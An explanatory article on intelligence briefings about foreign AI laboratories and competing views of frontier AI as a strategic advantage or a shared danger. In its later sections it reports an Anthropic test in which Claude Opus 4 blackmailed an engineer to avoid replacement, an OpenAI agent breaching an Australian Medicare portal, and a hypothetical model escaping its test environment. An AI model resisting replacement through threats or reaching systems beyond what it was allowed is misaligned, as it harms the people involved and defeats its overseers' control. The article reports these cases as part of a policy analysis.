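# Government intelligence briefings on foreign AI laboratories and frontier AI as a strategic advantage

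## What an intelligence briefing on a foreign AI laboratory is

In an intelligence briefing on a foreign AI laboratory, a government's intelligence agencies tell a decision-maker what a company or institute abroad can do with AI and what it may soon be able to do. Agencies have given similar briefings on foreign missile and nuclear programmes since the early Cold War. More recently, they have begun to cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the laboratories that train it. On 5 December 2026, the heads of the CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, both spoke publicly about AI. John Ratcliffe of the CIA stressed that the United States must keep its lead over China, as the Greek news site Enikos reported in *CIA* (2026), while Blaise Metreweli of MI6 wanted crisis hotlines with Beijing, according to Lin (2026) in *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with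 China*.

Both presumably drew on assessments that the public cannot read. An assessment is an agency's written judgement about a foreign actor, which analysts base on secret and open sources and usually grade by confidence. A briefing delivers that judgement, in speech or writing, to someone who may act on it. What is delivered can easily differ from the assessment, and a written judgement full of doubt can become a flat statement by the time a minister repeats it.

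Nearly all public information on the subject comes from American and British agencies looking at China. Outsiders know very little about what Chinese agencies tell Chinese leaders about OpenAI or Anthropic.

### From raw information to a judgement

Suppose a Chinese laboratory is rumoured to have trained a model as good as the best American one and to be holding it back. An intelligence agency would first collect open material, such as research papers, job advertisements and any open-weight models the laboratory has published (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), along with secret material, such as intercepted messages or reports from a source inside the company. No single piece of evidence would settle the matter. An engineer who boasts about the model in an intercepted message, for example, may be exaggerating.

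Analysts, who usually didn't collect the material themselves, then ask what else could explain it. A new building full of chips could mean an enormous training run or just a lot of customers. The analysts have to state their assumptions, such as how many chips such a training run needs, and write down a judgement that others can challenge.

Other agencies then challenge the draft. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence, coordinates this review for papers that represent all the American agencies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) describes the council working with every part of the intelligence community, the wider government, and foreign and outside experts in the foreword to its *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025). The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, in *The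 US Intelligence Community's Report*, lists the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Intelligence Agency and the FBI as participants in the following year's edition. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee does a comparable job. Coordination catches mistakes, since an agency that intercepts messages may know that another agency's prized source is repeating gossip, but it also moves the wording towards what every agency can accept.

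The last step is delivery. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee that the 2026 assessment she was presenting did not represent her "personal views or opinions" (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). This disclaimer is standard but useful, because the official who delivers a judgement chooses what to lead with and answers questions that the analysts never saw. A speech or an interview by an agency head is even less closely tied to the analysts' assessment, and comes without confidence grades or the objections of any agency that disagreed.

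### Probability and confidence

Intelligence analysts use two scales that readers often confuse. The probability scale expresses how likely something is to be true or to happen. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American analysts, assigns percentage ranges to ordinary words. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95, and "almost certainly" 95 to 99. British analysts use a similar yardstick with slightly different ranges.

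Confidence concerns the evidence under the estimate. The American agencies gave the standard definitions in their 2007 estimate of Iran's nuclear programme:

- **High confidence** generally means that the information is of high quality, or that the nature of the question allows a solid judgement. The judgement can still be wrong.
- **Moderate confidence** means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but is not good enough, or not well enough corroborated, for a higher grade.
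- **Low confidence** means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or that the analysts have serious worries about the sources.

Suppose analysts estimate a 70 per cent chance that a Chinese laboratory will match the best American model within six months. If the estimate rests on the word of one disgruntled former employee, their confidence in it is low, and next week's report could move it to 30 or 90 per cent. If it rests on purchase records, pictures of the data centre and their own tests of an earlier model, their confidence in the same 70 per cent may be high. Analysts can have high confidence in an estimate even when the outcome is completely uncertain, as with the toss of a coin they have examined carefully.

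Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence because readers confuse the two. A worse problem is that public versions of judgements tend to omit the confidence level. For example, the 2025 threat assessment reports that the CIA considers a research-related origin of COVID-19 more likely than a natural one. The passage doesn't mention that the CIA had low confidence in this view when it announced it in January 2025, or that several other agencies had earlier leaned towards a natural origin, also with low confidence. A one-line public judgement about a Chinese AI laboratory could have similar omissions.

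### Four audiences

The public gets the least information. ODNI publishes an unclassified Annual Threat Assessment under a provision of the intelligence authorisation law for fiscal 2021. Anyone can compare its wording with the previous year's and test the claims that rest on open information. In the 2025 edition, for example, the agencies wrote that Chinese firms already led the world in voice and image recognition, which an outside engineer could dispute with published results. The agencies also accused China of stealing hundreds of gigabytes of trade secrets and other intellectual property from firms on three continents, but they named no victims and gave no dates, so outsiders cannot check the accusation.

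Legislators hear more, in closed sessions and through classified annexes. The 2025 foreword offers policymakers further information "in a classified setting". The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), shows how much of an annex outsiders can see. It lists $568 million for one of the director's accounts and provides for further amounts that appear only in a classified schedule. That schedule goes to the appropriations committees of both chambers and to the president, who may publish it only in narrow circumstances. This annex concerns budgets, but outsiders are in much the same position with one on Chinese AI. They may know that it exists and who reads it, but not what it contains. A legislator who thinks the contents are wrong cannot easily explain why in public.

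Public warnings to industry are the easiest of the four to test. In February 2024 the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA, with foreign partners, issued one about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that had gained persistent access to American infrastructure networks. They described the intruders' techniques in enough detail for a company's security staff to search their own records, and the search is informative whether or not it finds a match. Attributing an intrusion to the Chinese state is harder because it often takes secret material, although private security firms sometimes reach the same conclusion on their own.

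The newest kind is the secret briefing to a company, which the CIA was giving to AI firms by December 2026. Outsiders can at most confirm that a meeting took place. Engineers from a frontier laboratory who attend can judge the content better, because they know roughly what a large training run requires and can tell whether a claim about a rival is plausible. But a company told that a competitor is close behind also has good reason to repeat the claim to investors and officials, and it isn't allowed to show them the evidence.

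### The public assessments of 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 edition, the agencies covered AI briefly, mostly in the chapter on China. Their best-known judgement was that Beijing "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's "most influential AI power" by 2030. On the scale in Directive 203, "almost certainly" means a probability of 95 per cent or more. That probability applies only to the existence of the strategy, and the agencies gave no odds on its success. China's State Council had already published a plan in 2017 to make the country a world centre of AI innovation by 2030. The word "displace" goes beyond that plan and is the agencies' reading of China's intent.

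The wording also changed in press coverage. A Reuters report that ran in BusinessWorld as *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say* gives the full sentence, but its opening summary says Beijing is seeking to displace the United States as the "top" AI power. "Top" suggests having the best models, while "most influential" could describe a country whose models are second best but cheap and used everywhere. A country could therefore achieve one of these goals without achieving the other.

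The rest of what the agencies wrote on Chinese AI in 2025 was either obvious or guarded. They noted a boom in generative AI and many new Chinese models. They thought the Chinese military "probably" planned to use large language models to create fake news and imitate people. They wrote that China had made progress with advanced 7-nanometre chip designs but would struggle to produce them in volume, at high quality, without the most advanced lithography machines. Two months earlier, DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, had shaken American stock markets with a cheap and capable model. Yet in the passage on AI the agencies named no laboratory and did not estimate the American lead, meaning the time a rival would need to catch up, although these are the two things a reader would most want from a briefing on a foreign laboratory.

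The 2026 edition of the US Annual Threat Assessment, released on 18 March 2026, gave AI a more prominent place. The agencies had organised the 2025 edition by actor, covering criminals and terrorists before hostile states. According to Wang (2026), in *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*, the new edition has three broad parts, including one on technological challenges that covers AI and quantum computing. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, interprets this as a structural shift towards treating technological rivalry as a contest over the components of national power, and reports that the new edition still includes the 2030 goal.

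Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) has the fullest set of quotations. The agencies now call AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor". They say China is driving AI adoption "at scale" at home and abroad through its talent, data, public money and foreign partnerships, and that progress by other powers is challenging American economic and security advantages. Since 2025, the emphasis has shifted from China's aims to its actions. However, adoption measures how widely a country uses AI, which is a poor guide to how good its best unreleased model is. The phrase "most capable competitor" ranks China above the other rivals but does not specify how close it is to the United States.

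The agencies' omissions are also informative. Defense One found almost nothing in the 2026 edition on AI in election interference and disinformation, which intelligence officials had discussed extensively in 2024. It discussed the omission alongside the Trump administration's dismantling of government work against misinformation, and noted that European officials were still warning about the problem. Foreign propagandists had not stopped using AI. So the agencies can drop a topic from the public assessment for reasons that have little to do with the threat, and presumably they can add one for such reasons too. A reviewer for The National Interest (2026) thought the new edition sharper than the analysis in the administration's own strategy documents, but complained that the agencies had hedged on the most pressing threats, including specific cyber operations already under way. China's government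 objects to such assessments in general. After the 2025 edition, its embassy spokesman in Washington, Liu Pengyu, said that the United States had long "hyped up" the China threat to preserve its military hegemony.

### Who has orders to assess foreign AI

In his October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI, President Biden told ODNI and National Security Council staff to review the country's intelligence priorities so that agencies could better identify foreign threats to the American AI industry and its chip supply. The instruction was mainly defensive, more about who might be stealing from American laboratories than about how good foreign ones were. It is doubtful whether the memorandum still binds the agencies, because in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it and had officials review the policies that followed from that order.

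The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is more direct and recommends that the government collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that may matter for national security. It would share the work among the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, the National Security Council, the White House science office and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department. The plan would also have the center evaluate the capabilities of American and rival systems, which would bring in people who can run a foreign model and publish what they find. But the plan only recommends actions and cannot by itself supply money or legal authority.

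Congress could supply both. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 has a title on AI with eleven sections. Several concern the agencies' own use of the technology, such as the labelling of AI outputs in targeting. Another covers "proliferation assessments", a term from nuclear weapons policy, on the export of AI-related technologies, and another covers intelligence sharing. A section outside the AI title deals with analytic standards, the subject of Directive 203. The committee reported the bill on 20 May 2026, and it was placed on the Senate's calendar. To become law, it still had to pass both chambers and be signed by the president.

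That leaves the Action Plan as the plainest statement of the task, and its full title begins "Winning the Race". Not everyone who reads intelligence on foreign laboratories agrees that its purpose is to help win a race. One view, close to Ratcliffe's, is that frontier AI is a strategic advantage, a superiority large and lasting enough to change what a state can make others do, and that one's own side has to win it and keep it. A second, close to Metreweli's, is that frontier AI is a danger rival states share, so intelligence on foreign laboratories should help governments manage the risk together. A third is that officials and companies often exaggerate what rivals can do, so anyone who receives such a claim should discount it before acting on it.

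## The view that frontier AI is an advantage to be won and kept

CIA director John Ratcliffe told an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington on 30 June 2026 that the capabilities of frontier AI models were "akin to digital nuclear weapons" (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). He said the comparison had come up in conversations with President Trump's national security and economic advisers, but he did not explain it. Much of his speech was about buying technology faster. The CIA had been taking up to two years to acquire a major new tool and at least nine months more to check its security. Ratcliffe wanted most purchases finished within six months because, he said, the nation that makes the best use of technology "will determine the global future". In The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency's tech approach*, Martin Matishak linked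 the speech to Ratcliffe's earlier promise to make the agency less averse to risk so that it could better confront foreign competitors, especially China.

The Trump administration was restricting exports of some of the most powerful models at about that time, according to *Dos activos estratégicos que requieren control*, a page from Argentina's defence university (UNDEF). The OECD's *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a machine-written summary, identifies the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and treats the restrictions as a response to the speech. The speech and the restrictions more likely both came out of the same discussions among Trump's advisers.

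Ratcliffe repeated the comparison on 5 December at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California, in an interview that Fox News Radio released as *CIA Director John Ratcliffe on Global Flashpoints & the AI Arms Race* (2026). Enikos reported him as saying that nuclear weapons had given the United States a strategic advantage that affected world politics for decades, and that AI could do the same. He put the United States ahead of China in the most powerful models but acknowledged that Beijing had narrowed the gap in some areas. Enikos did not name the areas or give the gap in months. Ratcliffe also said that AI could help with serious global problems and that people must keep the final decisions.

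Enikos also quoted him, in Greek, as saying that whoever wins today's technology race will lead the world of tomorrow. He had said almost the same thing in English two years earlier, as Trump's nominee for the job. In *Ratcliffe Opening Statement*, Ratcliffe (2025) told senators that America's adversaries, and China in particular, understood that the winner of the race in emerging technologies "will dominate the world of tomorrow". "Lead" is much weaker than "dominate", since a country can lead without controlling others, as the United States did in building the internet. The difference may only be one of translation, since the article's Greek headline has "dominate" where its quotation has "lead".

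The CIA director has consistently said that he wants the United States to stay ahead. He told senators in written answers that emerging technology is "likely to be decisive in determining the global balance of power" (The Washington Times, 2025). In a memo to CIA staff, he wrote that the country needs an advantage to keep China "in our rear-view window" (WFIN, *CIA director says China is #1 priority*). He made the same appeal at a defence summit in Pennsylvania in July 2026 (Amoussou, 2026, *Chine : les USA veulent préserver leur avance technologique*).

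It's less clear whether he thinks the race ever ends. He told the senators that America had to win "the war, the race on technology" and, in the same sentence, that it had to stay ahead. Under his predecessor, William Burns, the CIA was preparing for an "infinite race" with China, according to a talk by the agency's chief technology officer reported in The Washington Times (2024). An endless race calls for steady investment, but a race that one side can win permanently could justify much larger risks, because the loser never gets another chance.

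### How large an advantage

A strategic advantage has to be both large and lasting. An agency that could read all of a rival's military messages for one weekend might gain little unless that weekend fell in a crisis. People who speak of an AI advantage can mean anything from a brief lead to world domination, and the case for racing depends heavily on which they mean.

A temporary edge is a lead that the rival closes before the leader gets much use out of it. One expert in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* warned that a three-month gap between frontier models "can disappear quickly" if the other side is better at putting AI to military use. On this account, once models are good enough, the advantage depends on how fast an army deploys them, what data it has and whether it uses them in its command systems. A state could have the best model and still lose the advantage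 because of its own procurement rules, which is presumably why Ratcliffe spent so much of his June speech on them.

A compounding lead grows because the leader uses its AI to build better AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* puts the American lead at seven months. If a second country follows the same path L months behind, and model capability doubles every D months on some measure, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D). With a doubling time of a year, a seven-month lead is a factor of about 1.5. If AI then takes over much of the research and the doubling time falls to three months, the same seven-month lead soon becomes a factor of about five.

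In this example, the follower stays exactly seven months behind even though the gap in capability more than triples. The lead in months grows only if the leader has something the follower never gets, such as much more compute, or uses its lead to slow the follower down. Copying can shrink the lead in months even while the leader's own research is speeding up.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the largest claim. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for a project to "achieve complete world domination". He thought the likelihood of a project gaining one depended on how quickly AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the change took hours or days, the first project would probably have no competitor. If it took decades, several projects would probably go through it together, and if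 it took months or a few years, it could go either way. Bostrom added that a government with such an advantage might not use it, for moral reasons or from fear that the attempt would fail.

Ratcliffe's phrase "dominate the world" is close to Bostrom's idea, but he says nothing else in his speeches that commits him to it. In June, he said he wanted the United States to be the world's "dominant superpower", and it could be that even if China remained strong and independent.

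### The argument in steps

Ratcliffe has not set out his reasoning in full. Put together from his speeches and from other people who share the view, it goes roughly like this:

1. Frontier AI gives a state military, cyber and economic power.
2. AI speeds up AI research, so a lead grows.
3. A hostile state that had the lead would use it to coerce others.
4. Therefore, the United States and its allies must keep the lead and slow their rival down.

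In support of the first premise, Ratcliffe pointed in June to factory robots and to the war in Ukraine, where he cited an estimate that a Russian recruit who reaches the battlefield survives for 20 to 35 minutes, largely because of drones. The drone example is weak because most of those drones are cheap and flown by people, and none needs a frontier model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a better argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024) from the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with far more modern weapons destroyed a very large Iraqi army and lost a few hundred of its own soldiers. He reasoned that if AI can compress decades of military research into a few years, a modest lead in AI could produce a similar mismatch. The argument assumes a lot, because armies also have to build, test and learn to use what researchers invent. Those who think officials exaggerate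 what rivals can do often have this premise in mind.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised the second premise as a possibility in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems can help make smarter ones. But AI can speed up coding without speeding up research by the same amount, since researchers still have to wait for chips and for experiments to finish. The disputes over copying and measurement are both about this premise. A follower who can cheaply reproduce the leader's results does not fall further behind, and nobody can tell whether a lead is growing without a reasonable estimate of its current length.

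People who hold this view tend to assert the third premise without much argument. When Ratcliffe was asked in December which rival leader he trusted least, he replied "I don't trust any of them", according to the Associated Press' *CIA chief says Russia won't end Ukraine war this winter* (2026). China's conduct towards Taiwan and in the South China Sea gives American officials grounds to expect coercion, but distrust of a government is not evidence of what it would do with AI. A Chinese official who regards the United States as hostile could also accept all four steps with the countries reversed and conclude that China must get ahead.

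Ratcliffe, speaking at the Reagan Library, also said that he verifies what all adversaries tell him. Ronald Reagan liked to say "trust, but verify" about arms treaties with the Soviet Union, and he signed one in 1987. Distrust alone therefore doesn't rule out an agreement, as people who regard frontier AI as a shared danger point out. They also object to the argument's unstated assumption that whoever builds the most powerful AI will be able to control it.

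Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if it is possible to slow China without giving up too much, which is what the dispute over containment is about, and if the attempt does not do more harm than it prevents. It might, for instance, push laboratories on both sides to skip safety tests. Most of the people who would have to keep the lead work for private companies, so acting on the conclusion also means deciding whether spy agencies should share secrets with those companies and how officials should treat the researchers.

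### What a few months were worth in 2026

The best evidence for the view came out on the day of Ratcliffe's December interview. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the two companies announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

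If a Chinese laboratory had found the weaknesses first and told only China's security services, those services might have been able to read foreign messages or forge digital signatures until someone else noticed, depending on what the weaknesses allow. Instead, American organisations got a head start on repairs. Both companies brought forward their own switch to newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect, to the first half of 2027. A Chinese laboratory seven months behind would reach the same findings in about July 2027, just after the companies are due to finish.

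Most organisations will take much longer. In 2022, the American government set 2035 as its target for moving its systems to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. A lead of two years instead of seven months would give many more organisations time to switch, and hardly any would have time if there were no lead.

An earlier case shows how quickly such findings can come. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures that was meant to resist quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years before the company's Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher found the attack. The model worked for 60 hours, with usage costs of about $100,000. The attack effectively halved the key strength. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would cut an attacker's work from 2^128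 steps to 2^64, which a rich state could manage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed it yet, so the discovery did not harm the public.

Models can break into working government computer systems too. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that a misbehaving OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor. The breach is evidence for the first premise, but also against the unstated assumption that owners control what they build.

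The cryptographic findings are strong evidence that frontier AI gives its holder power in cyberspace, and that a few months of that power can matter. They are much weaker evidence that a lead grows. Two companies found such weaknesses separately, and other laboratories will probably find them too once their models are good enough, so the advantage looks temporary, though it was very useful. The episode did not lengthen the American lead, and the announcement may have shortened it slightly, because Chinese researchers now know that there is something to find.

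### Rivalry without a monopoly

Some people accept that states will compete over AI but doubt that any of them can win outright. The best-known statement of this position is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Two months earlier, Wang himself had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that America must win "the AI war".

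Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rivals would have good reason to stop any state that raced to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If the state succeeded, it could dominate them, and if it lost control of the system, they would suffer along with it. A large AI project is also easy to damage. Rivals could begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as hacking that quietly spoils a training run. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centres or their power supply, as a last resort with missiles.

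"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a government will not bid for sole control of advanced AI if it expects rivals to sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the great powers. To keep the stand-off stable, it recommends that states make clear what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough to avoid misunderstandings. It opposes a government crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which a congressional commission recommended in November 2024, because China would notice it and react. The rest of the strategy is closer to Ratcliffe's. It calls for keeping advanced chips and the parameters of powerful models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and for making more chips and drones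 in America.

MAIM would make errors in intelligence on foreign laboratories far more dangerous. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but whether a laboratory is close to superintelligence is a judgement about a trend, and analysts might hold it with low confidence. A government acting on a mistaken judgement could bomb a data centre that was serving ordinary customers. Sabotage would also come too late if analysts took too long, and they would have less time the faster AI sped up research.

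Sabotage also differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A nuclear power can wait, since it threatens to retaliate after an attack and can hide enough missiles to do so. Sabotage works only before the project succeeds, so a government that is unsure has a reason to strike early. Still, the basic objection to a simple race is a good one. If China's leaders believe that an American lead would let Washington dominate them, they are unlikely to let that lead grow without responding.

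### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Ratcliffe's comparison is partly sound. Governments treat frontier AI as a state concern, which they never did with search engines, and their spies collect secrets about it. Laboratories that once published most of their methods now withhold many of them, and Anthropic and OpenAI kept their cryptographic methods secret much as a weapons laboratory would have. The same cryptographic findings suggest that being first can matter too.

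But it mattered less for the bomb than he implies. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but this did not let it dictate to the Soviet Union, which tightened its grip on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in those years. Most of the decades of influence that Ratcliffe mentioned came after the monopoly ended, when American weapons deterred attacks on the United States and its allies. This was a strategic advantage in the ordinary sense, but far short of Bostrom's decisive one.

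Ownership is also very different, since the American government built and owned the bomb from the start, while private companies build and sell frontier AI. Ratcliffe first made the comparison in public at a vendor's conference, to an audience that included firms whose products he wanted to buy faster. In the same speech, he said that the CIA could not wait for a "risk-free approach" to new technology. That is reasonable for software but would be alarming for nuclear warheads. The companies also make decisions that would once have belonged to a government. Anthropic and OpenAI told Washington about the weaknesses they had found, but the companies themselves announced them publicly.

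AI is far easier to copy than nuclear weapons. A spy who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes large plants and usually years to produce, while a spy who steals a model's parameters needs only computers to run it. A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything, by training its own model on the answers the original gives to paying customers. Compute is AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, which is why people who hold this view care so much about export controls on chips. But chips are ordinary commercial goods that factories make by the million.

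Finally, a state can benefit fully from warheads it keeps locked away, but much of AI's value comes from everyday use. If a state locked away its best models, it would lose the economic power described in the first premise, and its army and companies would learn more slowly how to use them. Selling the models widely, however, lets rivals study them. Officials can reduce this conflict, though not remove it, by holding back a few especially dangerous abilities.

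Ratcliffe cites the nuclear age as an example of American strength. The same history includes the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments.

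## The view that frontier AI is a danger rival states share

Blaise Metreweli, the chief of MI6, wants something like the 1963 hotline for AI. In a speech at the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference in Qatar, she described a world between peace and war, in which states sabotage and hack each other with no settled rules about how a victim may respond (*Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, official transcript, 2026). Governments in that position can easily misjudge each other, and if autonomous AI tools are added, she said, "we may face unprecedented danger".

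She also said that MI6 listens to Britain's adversaries through "quiet channels" and that these adversaries are "often just as concerned" about the changes in the world. She did not name them. The remark is important to her case because a state has little reason to cooperate against a danger it does not fear.

### What Metreweli asked for

Metreweli said MI6 was tracking "potentially catastrophic risks". According to The Straits Times' *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026), she meant that AI might speed up the development of chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, and attacks on critical infrastructure and the cryptography that society relies on. She presumably mentioned cryptography because of the weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI announced the same day.

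Metreweli gave no probabilities or confidence levels, and "tracking" could mean anything from running a source inside a weapons programme to reading research papers. She also called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "imminent", but gave no date. People who want to win the AI race see this as a reason to achieve it first, but she wants ways to oversee and control AI in place before anyone achieves it.

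She proposed that Britain and China agree on crisis hotlines, incident reporting, testing, and the principle that "humans, not algorithms, must remain in control", as Lin reported. The principle has a precedent from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

A hotline helps when a government has little time to decide whether another has attacked it. Suppose the OpenAI agent that breached an Australian Medicare portal in June had broken into a Chinese hospital system instead. Chinese officials could reasonably have taken it for an American operation. Washington could call to explain, but a real attacker would give the same explanation, so Washington would also have to offer something Beijing could check, such as stopping the agent at an agreed minute. An explanation about a runaway agent would also be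 more believable if each side regularly reported its accidents to the other.

Metreweli also asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators test the most advanced models before release, to put defenders first when a model is good at attacking, and to keep people making the decisions as AI systems gain autonomy. Early testing matters most for open-weight models, because a company can switch off a dangerous model that runs only on its own servers but cannot take back one that people have downloaded. Many open-weight models are Chinese, so a testing scheme without China would miss many of them. Alibaba said in August that its Qwen models had passed three billion downloads in six months.

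The head of MI6 said of the agency's own access, "we're with the labs, we are alive to the algorithms", according to ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). She said this gave MI6 a "privileged view", but by "with the labs" she could have meant occasional meetings or close joint work. The remark may make her other requests harder to grant, since a Chinese company that opens its models to British testers will want to know whether they report to MI6.

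### The Manchester Compact

Five days before the speech, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He had announced the basic plan by September, when he presented Britain as an honest broker, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for the compact:

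- AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham relied heavily on the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models rather than a spy agency, and had it publish the letter in which it briefed him on AI risk. According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the institute's leaders told him that developers still have no way to make sure a model always does what they want. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems.

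If they are right, nobody can yet guarantee the first half of the first guardrail. Reporting incidents and letting experts in are much easier. The four guardrails include no pause and no limit on how capable models may become, and G20 agreements are not normally legally binding. All this makes it easier for China and the United States to sign the compact and to ignore it afterwards.

### How far the danger is shared

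The argument for cooperation starts from harms that a state can suffer even if it leads the AI race, and even if a rival's laboratory built the model that caused them. A company may lose control of a system it built, or a small group may use a model to make a weapon that no government wants it to have. Metreweli said, "No nation can make this exponential tech safe alone."

Loss of control is the clearest case of a shared danger. Anthropic tested one form of it in 2025 by giving its model Claude Opus 4 access to the emails of a fictional company. The emails revealed that an engineer planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In most runs, the model threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead, though Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave blackmail as a last resort. The test shows that a model can act against the people in charge of it, but not how often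 this would happen in ordinary use. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than one in ten for the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Even a much smaller chance would give Beijing and Washington a strong common interest in preventing it.

Most public evidence of this kind comes from Western companies' disclosures about their own models. Chinese laboratories train similar systems in similar ways, so their models probably have similar problems. Intelligence on those problems could add to what is publicly known.

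Some forms of misuse threaten states less equally than others. An engineered disease would cross borders, so no government could count on escaping it. But a state might tolerate AI-assisted cyberattacks that spare its own people, as Russia has long tolerated criminal hackers who leave Russian victims alone. Weak cryptography falls somewhere in between, since it can expose everyone who uses it, but the first state to find a weakness may prefer to exploit it quietly. The case for working with rivals is therefore much stronger on biological weapons and loss of control than on hacking.

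Where states share the danger, an agency can use what it knows about a foreign laboratory to warn others. Suppose MI6 learned from a source in Shanghai that a new model had broken out of its test environment. An agency concerned only with the race would mainly want to know how capable the model was. MI6 could also tell British and American laboratories to look for the same behaviour. It could warn Beijing too, because the laboratory might have hidden the accident from its own government. But a warning to Beijing might expose the source, who could be imprisoned or killed.

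Governments sometimes hide accidents. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until monitors in Sweden had picked up the radiation. Later that year, states agreed on a convention that requires early notice of nuclear accidents. An AI accident gives off nothing that a monitor abroad could detect, so unless the laboratory reports it, other governments may learn of it only from a spy or from the damage it causes.

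### What intelligence can verify

Arms control treaties have used intelligence for verification since 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first agreements limiting their strategic weapons. Each side checked the other with "national technical means", which meant its own satellites, radars and listening posts, so neither had to let inspectors in or take the other's word. Both governments promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring or deliberately hide things from it.

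Satellites could count missile silos and submarines but not spare missiles in a warehouse, so the negotiators of the 1972 agreement on offensive weapons limited launchers rather than missiles. Monitoring also uncovered at least one large violation. In 1983, American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow it, and the Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989.

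Several parts of an AI project are about as visible as a missile silo. A large data centre takes many months to build, and satellites can see its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. It gives off heat and draws as much electricity as a town. The most advanced chips come from very few factories, so governments can track many of them through sales records, though smuggling makes the count less certain. Agencies can therefore roughly estimate how much compute a country has.

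Satellite images cannot show what the computers in a data center are doing. A data center used to train a forbidden model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions. A researcher can carry algorithms in memory, and a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, fit on a few portable drives.

Better algorithms would also weaken any limit based on compute. Suppose a treaty banned training runs that need more than 100,000 chips, and researchers then cut the number needed for the same result by two-thirds every year. After two years, a laboratory could match a banned run with about 11,000 chips, and after three with about 3,700, which would be much easier to hide. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, which would then cover more and more ordinary businesses.

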